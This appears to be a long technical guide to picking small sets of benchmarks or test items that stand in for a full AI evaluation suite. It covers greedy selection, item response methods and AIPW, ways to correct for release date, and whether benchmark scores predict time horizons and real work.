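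| Tests kept | Calculation | Correlation with the total |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 3 / √(1 × 12) | 0.87 |
| Two from the same subject | 6 / √(3.6 × 12) | 0.91 |
| One from each subject | 6 / √(3.2 × 12) | 0.97 |
| Any three | 9 / √(7 × 12) | 0.98 |

These figures are somewhat flattering, since the kept tests are themselves part of the total.

One test from each subject works better than two from the same subject because the subject abilities partly cancel. The sum of two coding tests has a variance of 3.6, of which the general factor contributes 2.4 and coding ability 0.8. With one test from each subject, the general factor still contributes 2.4, but coding and maths ability together contribute only 0.4.

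The simplest selection method is to keep the tests with the highest loadings on the general factor, but it can select tests that largely duplicate each other. Suppose the coding tests correlated at 0.9 with each other and the maths tests at 0.7, with everything else unchanged. Each coding test would correlate with the total at 0.89 and each maths test at 0.84, so this method would keep both coding tests. Together, those two would correlate with the total at 0.92, while one coding test and one maths test would reach 0.97. The gap may be smaller on real benchmarks. If the table used Epoch AI's median correlations of 0.79 within a subject and 0.68 between subjects, the two pairs would reach 0.94 and 0.97.

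Another method is to cluster benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together and keep one from each cluster, usually the one that correlates best with the others. The clusters should be based on the scores rather than the benchmarks' names or formats. For example, in the factor analysis by Maimon and colleagues, SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage, shared a factor with XSum, which asks for a summary of a news story.

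Factor analysis also shows which benchmarks have no good substitute. If the common factors explain little of a benchmark's variance, the benchmark either is noisy or measures something that the others don't.

Greedy selection builds the set one benchmark at a time:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. Try adding each remaining benchmark, and measure how well the enlarged set predicts the scores of interest.
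3. Keep the benchmark that gives the best prediction.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out or the gains become negligible.

In the original four-test example, the first step of greedy selection is a tie. If the evaluator starts with a coding test, the second step adds a maths test, because 0.97 is higher than 0.91. Greedy selection never reconsiders an earlier choice, so it can miss the best set. The word *submodular* in the title of *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) refers to diminishing returns, which means that a benchmark never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. Under that condition, a greedy set is guaranteed to have at least 63% of the value of the best set of the same size. Some measures of accuracy don't meet the condition, because two benchmarks may be useful only in combination.

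### Five benchmarks out of 133

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, applied greedy selection to a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks from May 2026, with 23% of the cells filled. Their program, BenchPress, predicts the missing scores. It converts percentages to log-odds, standardises each column and fits

predicted score = overall mean + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

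The offsets represent how strong the model is and how high scores on the benchmark tend to be. The two products account for a model doing better on some kinds of benchmark than on others. In each product, the u describes the model and the v describes the benchmark. Using two factors gave the smallest error on hidden scores in a separate comparison of how many to use.

| Benchmarks allowed | First five chosen | Median error |
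|---|---|---|
| Any | GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.93 points |
| Cheap ones only | GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, MATH-500, AIME 2026 | 4.55 points |

Both sets did clearly better than benchmarks picked at random. But the reported errors are biased low, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the sets using the same scores that they then predicted. They also counted each benchmark in the set that had been run as a prediction with zero error. For a model with 30 published scores, including scores on all five chosen benchmarks, the reported median error is therefore the 40th percentile of the errors on the 25 scores that BenchPress had to predict.

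In a stricter test, BenchPress predicted scores for 27 newer models, using data from other models only if they were released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points with one of the new model's scores known, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The known scores again counted as zero errors, so some of this improvement comes from counting more zeros rather than from better predictions. With ten of 30 scores known, the overall median is the 25th percentile of the errors on the other 20.

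These errors are small enough for deciding whether a benchmark is worth running, but often too large for choosing between models with similar scores. In another test, which hid half of each model's known scores, BenchPress ranked pairs of models correctly on a benchmark 84% of the time, and 92% of the time when their scores were at least five points apart.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked GPT-5.5 to predict scores from those of similar models. Its median error was 4.7 points with the names of the models and benchmarks hidden, about the same as BenchPress's, and 3.5 points with the names shown. The names may have helped because GPT-5.5 remembered leaderboard results, which would not help it predict scores for a model that nobody has tested.

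### Choosing items within a benchmark

If a model scores 70% on a benchmark, its score on 50 random items will differ from that by about five points on average. Four methods are meant to reduce this error by using results from calibration models, which have already answered the whole benchmark.

**Random sampling with regression** is the simplest:

1. Draw a random sample of items.
2. Fit an equation that predicts the calibration models' full scores from their answers to the sample.
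3. Run the new model on the sample and put its answers into the equation.

In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) used a version of this that works from the total score on the sample. They drew 10,000 samples from each of six benchmarks, and the median error was below three points even with 200 items or fewer.

**Clustered anchor items** are the method of Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*:

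1. Describe each item by the calibration models' answers to it, or by its difficulty and loadings in an item response model.
2. Sort the items into as many clusters as there are items to keep.
3. Keep the item nearest the centre of each cluster as its anchor.
4. Run the new model on the anchors, and weight each result by the share of all items in its cluster.
5. Combine this estimate with the item response model's prediction for the whole benchmark.

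The weight on the direct estimate in the last step is

λ = b² / (σ²/n + b²)

where b is the typical bias of the item response prediction, σ² is the variance of a single answer and n is the number of items. With random items, a score of 70% and a bias of three points, λ is 0.30 for 100 items and 0.63 for 400. The more items the model answers, the less the estimate relies on the item response model.

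**Selection by information** is the main method in *metabench*. The information that an item provides about a model of ability θ is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

where a is the item's slope and P is the model's chance of success. An item that the model has a 50% chance of solving provides 25 times as much information as an equally steep one with a 99% chance.

1. Remove items that nearly every model solves or that don't correlate with the total.
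2. Use random sampling to cut each benchmark to 350 items, and fit an item response model to them.
3. Divide the range of abilities into bands, and keep the most informative item in each.
4. Predict the full scores from the estimated abilities and the scores on the kept items, using all six benchmarks together.

**Adaptive testing**, the approach of *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), chooses different items for each model:

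1. Fit an item response model to the calibration models' answers.
2. Give the new model an item and estimate its ability.
3. Choose the unused item with the most information at that ability.
4. Update the estimate and repeat until it is precise enough.

The standard error of the ability estimate is about 1/√(total information). If every item has a slope of 1, 100 items that a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly give a standard error of 0.20. Matching that with items it has a 95% chance of answering correctly would take more than 500. Because an adaptive test gives each model different items, the evaluator has to report estimated abilities or expected full scores instead of percentages correct. An early adaptive version in *tinyBenchmarks* gave better estimates on MMLU, but took over five minutes to run.

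The two studies from 2024 reported these results:

| Selection | Items kept | Original items | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| tinyBenchmarks: MMLU | 100 | about 14,000 | about 2 points on average |
| tinyBenchmarks: Open LLM Leaderboard | 600 | about 29,000 | about 2 points on average |
| tinyBenchmarks: HELM Lite | 1,000 | about 10,000 | about 2 points on average |
| tinyBenchmarks: AlpacaEval 2.0 | 100 | 805 | about 2 points on average |
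| metabench: six benchmarks | 858 | 28,632 | 1.24 points per benchmark, 0.58 for their mean |

The *metabench* errors are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight. The best of 10,000 random selections of the same size had an error of 0.80 points on the mean of the six benchmarks, about 0.2 points higher than the error from careful selection.

These results are dated because they come from much weaker models, and leading models have since saturated benchmarks such as MMLU. Evaluators can reuse the methods but should choose the items again.

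*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2026) gives more reason for caution. It examines how often a small subset of a benchmark ranks two models correctly, depending on the gap between their scores on the full benchmark. In many settings, carefully chosen subsets ranked models no more consistently than random ones. If two models had true scores of 70% and 75% and their errors were unrelated, 100 random items would rank them correctly about 79% of the time.

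Other researchers are still improving the algorithms. Zhang, Guo and colleagues, in *SparseEval*, treat the choice of anchor items as an optimisation problem. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) does not require earlier models to have answered the same items. It proves that using mismatched answers is at least as efficient as using only matched ones.

### What happens with stronger models

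Zhang, Dorner and Hardt compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks with between 277 and 50,000 items. Six benchmarks came from HELM Lite, with 83 models, and seven from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 448 models. Five were from GLUE, with 87 models, and the last was ImageNet, an image-recognition test, with 110 models. Each method could use 50 items to estimate a new model's full score, and its error was the average gap between the estimated and true scores. The researchers repeated every experiment 100 times.

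In the first experiment, a random three quarters of the models served for calibration and the rest as new models. In the second, the weakest half served for calibration and the strongest 30% as new models. This table gives the average errors in percentage points, including results from a repeat with 200 items:

| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Similar models, 200 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
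|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of random items | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on random items | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Regression, best of 10,000 samples | 2.7 | 1.4 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Lasso (regression that drops most items) | 3.6 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
| Items and weights optimised together | 3.0 | 1.9 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Principal components | 3.7 | 2.1 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Weighted anchor items | 4.9 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
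| Anchor items with regression | 3.6 | 4.1 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| Anchor items with item response model | 3.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Combined method from tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW (corrected average) | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

On similar models, regression on random items beat most elaborate methods. Searching through 10,000 samples reduced its error only from 2.9 to 2.7 points, so the choice of items mattered much less than learning how the sample relates to the full benchmark. The choice of benchmarks mattered more in the BenchPress study, perhaps because 50 random items represent one benchmark fairly well, but five random benchmarks can easily miss whole domains.

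On stronger models, regression did far worse than a plain average. One reason is that it pulls predictions towards the calibration models' average. Suppose those models average 50%, their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a 50-item sample adds noise of about 7 points. The best straight-line prediction is then only two thirds as far from 50% as the sample score is. This reduces the error for models similar to the calibration models, but for a new model with a true score of 90%, regression would predict about 77%.

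With 200 items, that error would shrink to about four points. In the study it fell only from 13.6 to 11.1, so this can't be the whole explanation. The regression probably also gave weight to items that distinguish weak models from each other but help little with strong ones.

Only AIPW, short for augmented inverse propensity weighting, beat the plain average on stronger models. It predicts from the calibration models' answers how likely the new model is to solve each item, then uses those predictions to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample:

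estimate = sample score + (1 − n/N) × (mean prediction for the other items − mean prediction for the sample)

where n is the number of sampled items and N the number in the whole benchmark. Suppose a model gets 60% on 50 items from a very large benchmark. If the predicted success rate is 65% for the sample and 60% for the rest, the sample was easy and the estimate drops to 55%. Poor predictions make this correction less useful, but with enough items they don't bias the result. AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks in the second experiment, though its advantage almost disappeared with 200 items.

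Zhang and colleagues also write that plain averaging beats every other method if it uses twice as many items. Their average results support this for stronger models, but not for similar ones, where averaging 100 items gave an error of 3.3 points and regression on 50 items gave 2.9.

The second experiment is harsher than most real cases because it leaves a gap between the calibration models and the new ones. The problem is milder for an evaluator who can calibrate on last month's best models. Maia Polo and colleagues found their method reliable on recent models, but a recent model isn't necessarily stronger than the earlier ones. The risk of error is greatest when a new model is a large advance, which is also when people most want an accurate score.

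### Choices the algorithms leave open

An evaluator can include cost by dividing each benchmark's gain in accuracy by its price. BenchPress lost only about 0.6 points of accuracy when restricted to cheap benchmarks. Within a benchmark of short questions, running more random items is often simpler than using a method such as AIPW. AIPW is more worthwhile when each item is an agentic task that takes hours. On models similar to the calibration models, AIPW with 50 items matched a plain average of 100, and on stronger models it matched a plain average of about a third more items. But it needs the calibration models' answers to individual items, which are scarce.

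Remaining headroom matters because a benchmark can predict well across a whole table and still fail to distinguish the leading models. The BenchPress table runs from models with a billion parameters to GPT-5.5, so a test that separates small models from large ones can be selected even if the leading models all score close to 100%. Someone who compares only leading models should repeat the selection on those models and prefer tests that the models still often fail.

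Methods that minimise average error may leave out tests of rare but important abilities. For example, a test of a dangerous skill that correlates with nothing else helps little in predicting the other 132 benchmarks, so greedy selection may omit it even though no other test can replace it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that a benchmark with a predictable score can still be necessary, since running it can reveal where a model fails. It is safer to fix the required tests first and use the algorithm to select the rest.

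The same problem arises within benchmarks. Chemistry makes up about 2% of MMLU, so a random sample of 100 items contains two chemistry questions on average, and one sample in nine contains none. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* uses models' internal activations to identify concepts that a benchmark covers poorly and concepts on which a model is weak.

Some redundancy among metrics is worth keeping. Greedy selection sometimes chose two editions of AIME. Zeng and Papailiopoulos attribute this to the benefit of averaging out noise when no better cheap test remained. A second test of the same ability can also expose contamination, especially if its items are private. Kipnis and colleagues built two versions of *metabench* with no items in common and trained three small Llama models on the first. Scores on that version rose by 5.8 to 8.1 points, but scores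 on the other rose by only 0.4 to 3.3.

You need many items to detect a gap of that size. If a model scores about 70% on two equally hard tests of 200 items each, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to nine points. Detecting a five-point gap at the usual 95% level takes about 650 items per test, close to the size of the whole reduced *metabench*.

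## Testing whether the few metrics track the whole

In the four-test example, one coding test and one maths test correlated at 0.97 with the total of all four. Much of that agreement arises because the two tests make up half of the total. Real score tables also mix old models with new ones, which raises every correlation, and in many of them a random selection of tests tracks the total nearly as well as a careful one. An evaluator should correct for all three problems before checking whether the metrics predict anything outside the table.

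### A subset is part of its own total

If 20 tests are unrelated and have equal variance, the sum of any ten correlates at 0.71 with the total of all 20, even though those ten carry no information about the other ten. For *k* out of *n* such tests, the correlation is √(*k*/*n*).

The remedy is to compare the kept tests with the omitted ones only:

r = D / √(B × E)

D is the sum of the correlations between each kept test and each omitted test. B is the sum of the correlations among the kept tests, and E is the sum of those among the omitted tests. B and E include each test's correlation of 1 with itself.

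- With one test kept from each subject, D is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.8, and B and E are both 3.2. The correlation falls from 0.97 to 0.88.
- With both coding tests kept, D is 2.4, and B and E are both 3.6. The correlation falls from 0.91 to 0.67.

If the total is a formative index that someone has to publish, the original figure of 0.97 still correctly describes how closely the short version follows the long one. But anyone who claims that a few benchmarks show how a model would do on the rest needs the lower figure.

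### Old and new models in one table

Later models do better on almost every test, so comparing models with a wide range of release dates inflates the correlations between tests, as Epoch AI noted about its own data.

A partial correlation measures how far two tests x and y agree once their shared relation to release date d is taken out:

r(x, y without d) = (r_xy − r_xd × r_yd) / √((1 − r_xd²)(1 − r_yd²))

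If two tests correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.7 each with release date, their partial correlation controlling for release date is (0.8 − 0.49)/0.51, or 0.61. If they correlate at only 0.6 with each other, the partial correlation is 0.22.

Suppose that scores on each of the four tests in the example correlate at 0.7 with release date. The last column below shows how well someone could predict scores on the omitted tests from release date alone.

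| Tests kept | Correlation with the total | With the omitted tests | With the omitted tests, date removed | Release date alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One from each subject | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Both coding tests | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.74 |

In the second row, the release date is a better guide to the maths scores than the two coding tests are.

Correlations are hard to interpret, but they translate into something more useful. If both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped, the share of model pairs that the kept tests put in the right order is

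1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If two measures have a correlation of 0.97, they rank 92% of pairs of models in the same order. The share falls to 74% at a correlation of 0.68 and 59% at 0.27, compared with 50% by chance. A buyer who used the two coding tests to compare models of the same age would therefore be wrong about which is better at maths about two times in five.

Correcting the scores for release date also removes real progress, so the correction suits a buyer but not someone tracking progress over years. The same applies to correcting for model size, as Kearns did before looking for factors. If a table has enough recent models, it is simpler to compute the correlations only among models released within a few months of each other.

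### Random subsets as a baseline

An R² of 0 means that predictions of scores on the omitted benchmarks were no better than the average score. A high R², such as 0.92, is less impressive if five randomly chosen benchmarks predict about as well. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* compares its selections with random ones on 11 score tables. It chooses benchmarks using nine tenths of the models, then predicts the remaining models' scores on the benchmarks it did not choose. It recommends a method called facility location, which measures each benchmark's correlation with the most similar benchmark in the selected set and adds whichever benchmark raises the sum of these correlations most.

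| Score table | Benchmarks run | R², facility location | R², random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects, 5,452 models | 1 | 0.860 | 0.751 |
| MMLU subjects, 5,452 models | 5 | 0.919 | 0.890 |
| Text-embedding tasks, 263 models | 1 | 0.659 | 0.502 |
| Text-embedding tasks, 263 models | 5 | 0.767 | 0.744 |
| BenchPress, 83 models | 5 | 0.053 | 0.120 |

Selecting benchmarks instead of choosing them at random helps most when evaluators can run only one or two. With five, a random choice does nearly as well on the first two tables, and on the text-embedding tasks the remaining gap is not statistically significant.

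The last row shows that selection can fail when the score table is small and has many gaps. Another selection method in the same study chose five BenchPress benchmarks that, according to the estimated correlations, should have explained 76% of the variance in the other scores. On held-out models the R² was −0.085, slightly worse than predicting the average every time. Too few models had scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations well.

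This seems to contradict Zeng and Papailiopoulos, whose chosen benchmarks clearly beat random ones on a larger BenchPress table. Their comparison was more favourable to selection because they chose and judged the benchmarks on the same scores. Coverage probably mattered too, since a benchmark in their table has scores for about 20 of the 84 models on average, so five random ones give a typical model about one known score. Popular benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond give more models a known score to predict from, and each known score also counts as an error of zero. A fair random baseline would draw only from benchmarks with coverage similar to that of the chosen ones.

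Predictions usually got worse when the study held out whole model families instead of random models. The study also selected benchmarks using old models and predicted the scores of newer ones, and facility location still ranked at or near the top. But if new models score higher than old ones across the board, a method can get a higher R² just by detecting that they are new. In one table, a cruder method led until the study measured errors against the new models' own average.

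### Zhu's structural and predictive tests

Zhu applied several of these corrections to a practical question, whether benchmarks of paid work measure anything that a general score doesn't. The data come from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Of 548 model configurations, 421 had scores on enough benchmarks to qualify, and 96 had scores on all 12 that Zhu used. Four of the 12 are economic benchmarks:

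- GDPval, which compares the quality of professional work
- Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of technical tasks in a terminal
- τ³-Banking, which simulates banking workflows
- τ²-Bench, which tests whether agents use tools correctly

The other eight cover science, knowledge, coding, long texts and following instructions.

Zhu wrote down four hypotheses with numerical thresholds, the second in two parts, before capturing the data. The plan preceded the data by only 59 minutes, and the evidence for that is the computer's own file record. However, Zhu reports the failures and lists the departures from the plan.

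| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of the shared variance | 74.5%, met |
| That factor follows release date | R² of at least 0.30 | 0.505, met |
| Removing release date shrinks its share | By at least 15 points | 14.9 points, not met |
| The economic benchmarks form their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps such a factor | It keeps only one factor, not met |
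| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | 95% interval above zero | 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055), met |

The near miss in the third row means little, because the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points. With one row per base model, as Zhu originally planned, the drop was 24.1 points, which would have passed.

To examine the hypothesis of an economic factor, Zhu also tried three factors, although the rule allowed only one. All four economic benchmarks then had their highest loadings on the same factor, from 0.50 to 1.01. But that factor was not limited to economic benchmarks. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, had a loading of 0.69 on it, higher than two of the economic benchmarks.

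The last hypothesis needed a prediction test, which works as follows:

1. Remove one economic benchmark from the table.
2. Divide the 96 configurations into five groups, and set one group aside.
3. Fit three factors to the other 11 benchmarks, using only the four remaining groups.
4. Learn from those groups how the factors relate to the removed benchmark.
5. Predict the removed benchmark's scores for the group set aside, and repeat for the other groups and benchmarks.

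Refitting the factors each time matters, because otherwise the models being predicted would have helped to define them. Zhu compared the three factors with simpler predictors. Errors are in standard deviations of the benchmark's scores:

| Predictor | Typical error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 0.741 | 0.459 |
| Mean of the other benchmarks | 0.474 | 0.771 |
| First factor only | 0.950 | 0.110 |
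| Three factors | 0.433 | 0.808 |
| Three factors plus facts about the model | 0.438 | 0.800 |

Release date and scale explain almost half the variance. The mean of the other benchmarks explains 58% of the remaining variance, which is a fairer measure of its value than its raw R² of 0.771. Using the three factors reduces the mean squared error by another 0.037, which lowers the typical error by about 9%. The first factor did badly on its own even though it accounts for much of the shared variance, so Zhu was right to use the plain mean as the baseline.

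The gain appears on GDPval, Terminal-Bench and τ³-Banking individually, but the interval for τ²-Bench includes zero. The gain hardly changes when the data include only one row per base model (0.038), and it appears with anywhere from two to five factors.

The gain from using three factors instead of the mean depends on the prediction method. The figures for the mean and the three factors come from ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients, and a similar linear method gave almost the same gain. Two methods that build decision trees reversed the result on all four benchmarks, with squared errors rising by 0.23 and 0.18 when three factors replaced the mean. A tree approximates a straight line with a series of steps, which takes more data as the number of inputs grows, and 96 rows is not many. The tree methods also predicted worse than ridge regression from the mean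 alone, so the linear result deserves more weight, but the gain is modest because it appears with only some methods.

### Why the two tests disagree

The structural test showed no separate economic factor, yet more than one factor helped to predict economic scores. These results can both be true because the tests have very different thresholds. Parallel analysis keeps a second factor only if it is larger than random data would produce, and the second factor in Zhu's data was well below that level. Extra information passes a prediction test if it reduces the error by more than chance would.

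The four-test example shows the same split without any noise. Parallel analysis keeps one factor. When the first coding test is predicted from the plain sum of the other three tests, R² is 0.57. A regression that can give the second coding test more weight than the maths tests raises it to 0.67. The distinction between coding and maths is real but too small to pass the structural test, and ignoring it makes the prediction less accurate.

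Zhu's result does not show that economic benchmarks measure a special ability. The three factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average (0.048), so the mean loses information about non-economic tests too. And when Zhu removed one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors. Zhu did not run the stronger test of removing all four at once.

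Zhu recommends that anyone who introduces a benchmark run both tests:

1. Remove the effect of release date from every benchmark, fit factors that can correlate with each other, and check whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor.
2. Predict the new benchmark from several factors of the others, refitted for each group of models, and check whether this beats their mean by more than chance. Use a linear method and report tree methods beside it.

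According to Zhu, a benchmark that passes both checks adds a new ability to the set. One that passes only the second shares something with the other benchmarks beyond general capability, and one that passes neither measures general progress again.

The last verdict is too harsh on an original benchmark. If nothing else in the table resembles it, no combination of the other benchmarks will predict it and it can't form a factor with them, so it fails both tests for the opposite reason to a redundant one. Zhu accepts that such a benchmark needs evidence from outside the table. A quick way to tell the two cases apart is to check how well the mean predicts the new scores. The benchmark is redundant if the mean predicts them well, but it may be the most informative one in the table if the mean predicts them badly and repeated runs give consistent scores.

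### Predicting time horizon

A summary metric that passes every internal check could still measure only how well models take tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares its capability scale with METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The researchers fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 when they used single benchmarks instead of the capability scale.

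The formula, with time horizon in minutes, is

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, with a capability C of 2.65, this gives a horizon of about three hours, while METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. The prediction is exponential in C, so it is sensitive to small errors in C. If C is too high by 0.1 (about 2.4 ECI points), the predicted horizon is 45% too long.

The comparison favours the index because it covers more models than most single benchmarks do, which is unrelated to its quality. Twenty of the 38 benchmarks had fewer than five models in common with METR's data, so the median comes from the other 18. Six of those beat the index, and FrontierMath reached an R² of 0.97, but none of the six had more than 13 models and FrontierMath had about ten. The index had about 26, which leaves about ten for the test. With so few, an R² of 0.85 is compatible with a true value anywhere from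 about 0.5 to 0.95, so GPQA Diamond, at 0.75, may be no worse than the index.

The test lacks a baseline that uses only release date. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so their logarithm rises roughly linearly, and release date alone would predict it well. It would be useful for forecasters to know how much the index improves predictions among models from the same period.

People already use the relation to estimate missing time horizons. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* does this for Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, using values of Anthropic's own version of the index read off a published plot. Such predictions combine errors from reading the plot, from the index and from the fitted line, and the line may not hold beyond the range of models used to fit it.

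### Predicting work-like tasks

Time horizon comes mostly from software tasks with automatic scoring, so it is still close to a benchmark. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) tried to predict scores on GDPval, whose tasks come from people in 44 occupations. They had one language model write 50 typical requests for each of 43 of these occupations, and had another judge how ten AI models answered them. The resulting scores had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval scores for the same occupation, and in most comparisons they predicted GDPval at least as well as general capability benchmarks did. The requests cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with an estimated $500,000 or more for GDPval.

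Ten models give weak evidence, though. A rank correlation of 0.67 among ten models has a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.9, and averaging over occupations reduces that uncertainty less than it seems to, because the same ten models appear in each. The results also suggest that a separate score for every type of work may be unnecessary. In a related set of 143 benchmarks for particular work activities, 37 had a clear winner, and the same model won 35 of those. Either one ranking holds across most office work, or the judge consistently favors a certain kind of answer.

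In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) made a stricter comparison that others could copy. They tested whether scores on four common-sense benchmarks predict performance on eight tasks that should require common sense, such as working out what a character mistakenly believes. They first predicted performance from a model's size and its scores on three unrelated tests. They then added the common-sense scores and checked whether predictions improved for a model family left out of the fit.

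Only two of the eight tasks showed strong and consistent gains, and a third showed smaller ones. Predictions remained poor for sarcasm and for one test of social reasoning. A benchmark of social common sense rarely predicted social tasks better than a benchmark about physical objects did. The 23 models come from older families with at most 72 billion parameters, and one task had only 31 items, so the exact results may not hold for current systems. But raw correlations alone would not have shown how little the common-sense benchmarks added.

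### Predicting real work

Very few studies measure how changing the model affects what people produce. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 language models or with none. The tasks took 26 minutes on average, and experienced professionals graded the results.

Each year of progress in the models reduced the time people took by about 8%, while the time horizon of the best models grows more than sevenfold a year on the Rosetta Stone conversion. Both figures can be right, because a model that can already handle a half-hour task saves no extra time on it by becoming able to handle a ten-hour one. A large gain on one scale may therefore correspond to a small gain on another.

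Using an AI model raised grades for the quality of people's work by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Grades were no higher with newer models than with older ones, even though the newer models did better work alone. Merali's explanation is that people stop improving the work once it seems good enough. If so, a summary of what models do alone would overstate the benefit to someone who works with them. The participants used a plain chat window with few tools, which probably held back the stronger models, especially on tasks with many steps.

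Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used a policy change as a natural experiment. On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 became available, a US export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark. Hua tracked 297 of these developers on GitHub, where programmers propose changes to a project as pull requests and someone merges the accepted ones. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5, subtracting the change in that group to remove whatever affected everyone at the time.

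| Comparison | Change with the higher-scoring model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share merged within a week, with access to Fable 5 | +1.4 points | −1.4 to +4.3 |
| Share merged within a week, after five other upgrades | −0.9 points | −1.9 to +0.2 |
| Number merged per week, after upgrades | +2.4% | −4.9% to +10.2% |

None of these changes is statistically significant. But the study's title is stronger than its evidence supports, because the merge rate, like a saturated benchmark, had almost no room to improve. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users already got 93% of their pull requests merged within a week. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the people who opened them had merged 95% themselves, usually without anyone else's approval. The interval includes a gain of 4.3 percentage points, which would have eliminated more than half of the failures to merge within a week.

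These developers also didn't always use Fable 5 when they had access to it. After it returned, only 27% of their pull requests named it. And a merge count can't show whether people took on harder problems or spent less time on each one, which are two of the main reasons to pay for a better model. Hua's study does rule out a large, immediate rise in merged work from an 11-point gain on a benchmark. Any conversion of benchmark points into output needs its own evidence.

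### What to report and how good is good enough

Anyone who publishes a short summary can make it much easier to judge by reporting the following:

1. The correlation with the omitted tests, next to the one with the total.
2. The same correlation among models released at about the same time, and how many there are.
3. The results for release date alone, for the plain mean, and for at least 100 random subsets of the same size and similar coverage.
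4. Which models and benchmarks played no part in choosing or fitting the summary, with whole model families kept together.
5. The typical error and the worst misses, with an interval from resampling families.
6. At least one result from outside the score table, and how much room it left for improvement.
7. Any reasonable method of analysis that reversed the finding, as the tree methods did for Zhu.

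No single correlation is high enough for every purpose. These minimums are rules of thumb:

| Use | What to check | Reasonable minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between current models | Pairs ranked correctly on held-out tests similar to the buyer's work, among models of similar age | 80% of pairs, a correlation of about 0.81 |
| Tracking progress over years | The rate of progress after leaving out each category of benchmark in turn | The rates differ by less than the change in pace that someone wants to report |
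| Forecasting | Errors on new tasks for models released later | Clearly smaller than with release date or the mean, and 90% intervals that contain about 90% of the results |
| Setting a risk threshold | Dangerous models that the summary would have missed | No known misses, plus direct tests of the dangerous skill |

In the four-test example, the better pair of tests meets the first standard with a correlation of 0.88, but fails it after controlling for release date, which lowers the correlation to 0.68. A buyer with a lot at stake might want 90% of pairs of models ranked correctly, which requires a correlation of 0.95. Fifty predictions are enough for a rough check of the forecast intervals, since between 41 and 49 of the results should fall inside them.

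A summary metric can correlate at 0.95 with a dangerous skill and still miss a dangerous model, so correlation can't be the standard for risk. Evaluators also can't establish a low miss rate by counting misses. To be 95% confident that a summary misses fewer than one dangerous model in 20, they would need about 60 models known to be dangerous and no misses among them. A regulator can still use a general summary to decide which models to test first.

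## Keeping the scale comparable as tests and models change

Tracking AI models over several years requires a scale on which a point means the same in 2026 as in 2023. But leading models become too capable for the tests to measure, evaluators replace the tests, developers find new ways to train models, and refitting an index can change a model's score even if nobody has retested it. A trend line can therefore bend even if models keep improving at the same pace.

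### How quickly tests wear out

Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found that 29 were highly saturated, including 14 that were very highly saturated. Its saturation index is based on the scores of a benchmark's five best models, as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high, and 0.9 or more as very high.

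Of benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), Akhtar and colleagues call this trend modest and not statistically significant. Someone who replaces a saturated test with a recent one therefore has a fair chance of picking another that can't separate the leading models.

Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, partly because larger tests can distinguish between closer scores. If two models score around 90%, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 3 points on a test with 200 items and 0.6 points on one with 5,000. A three-point lead could easily be luck on the smaller test but not on the larger one. The leaders may also be tied because they are equally good. In that case, a stronger model could still pull ahead, and it would be a mistake to drop the test.

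### Linking old results to new ones

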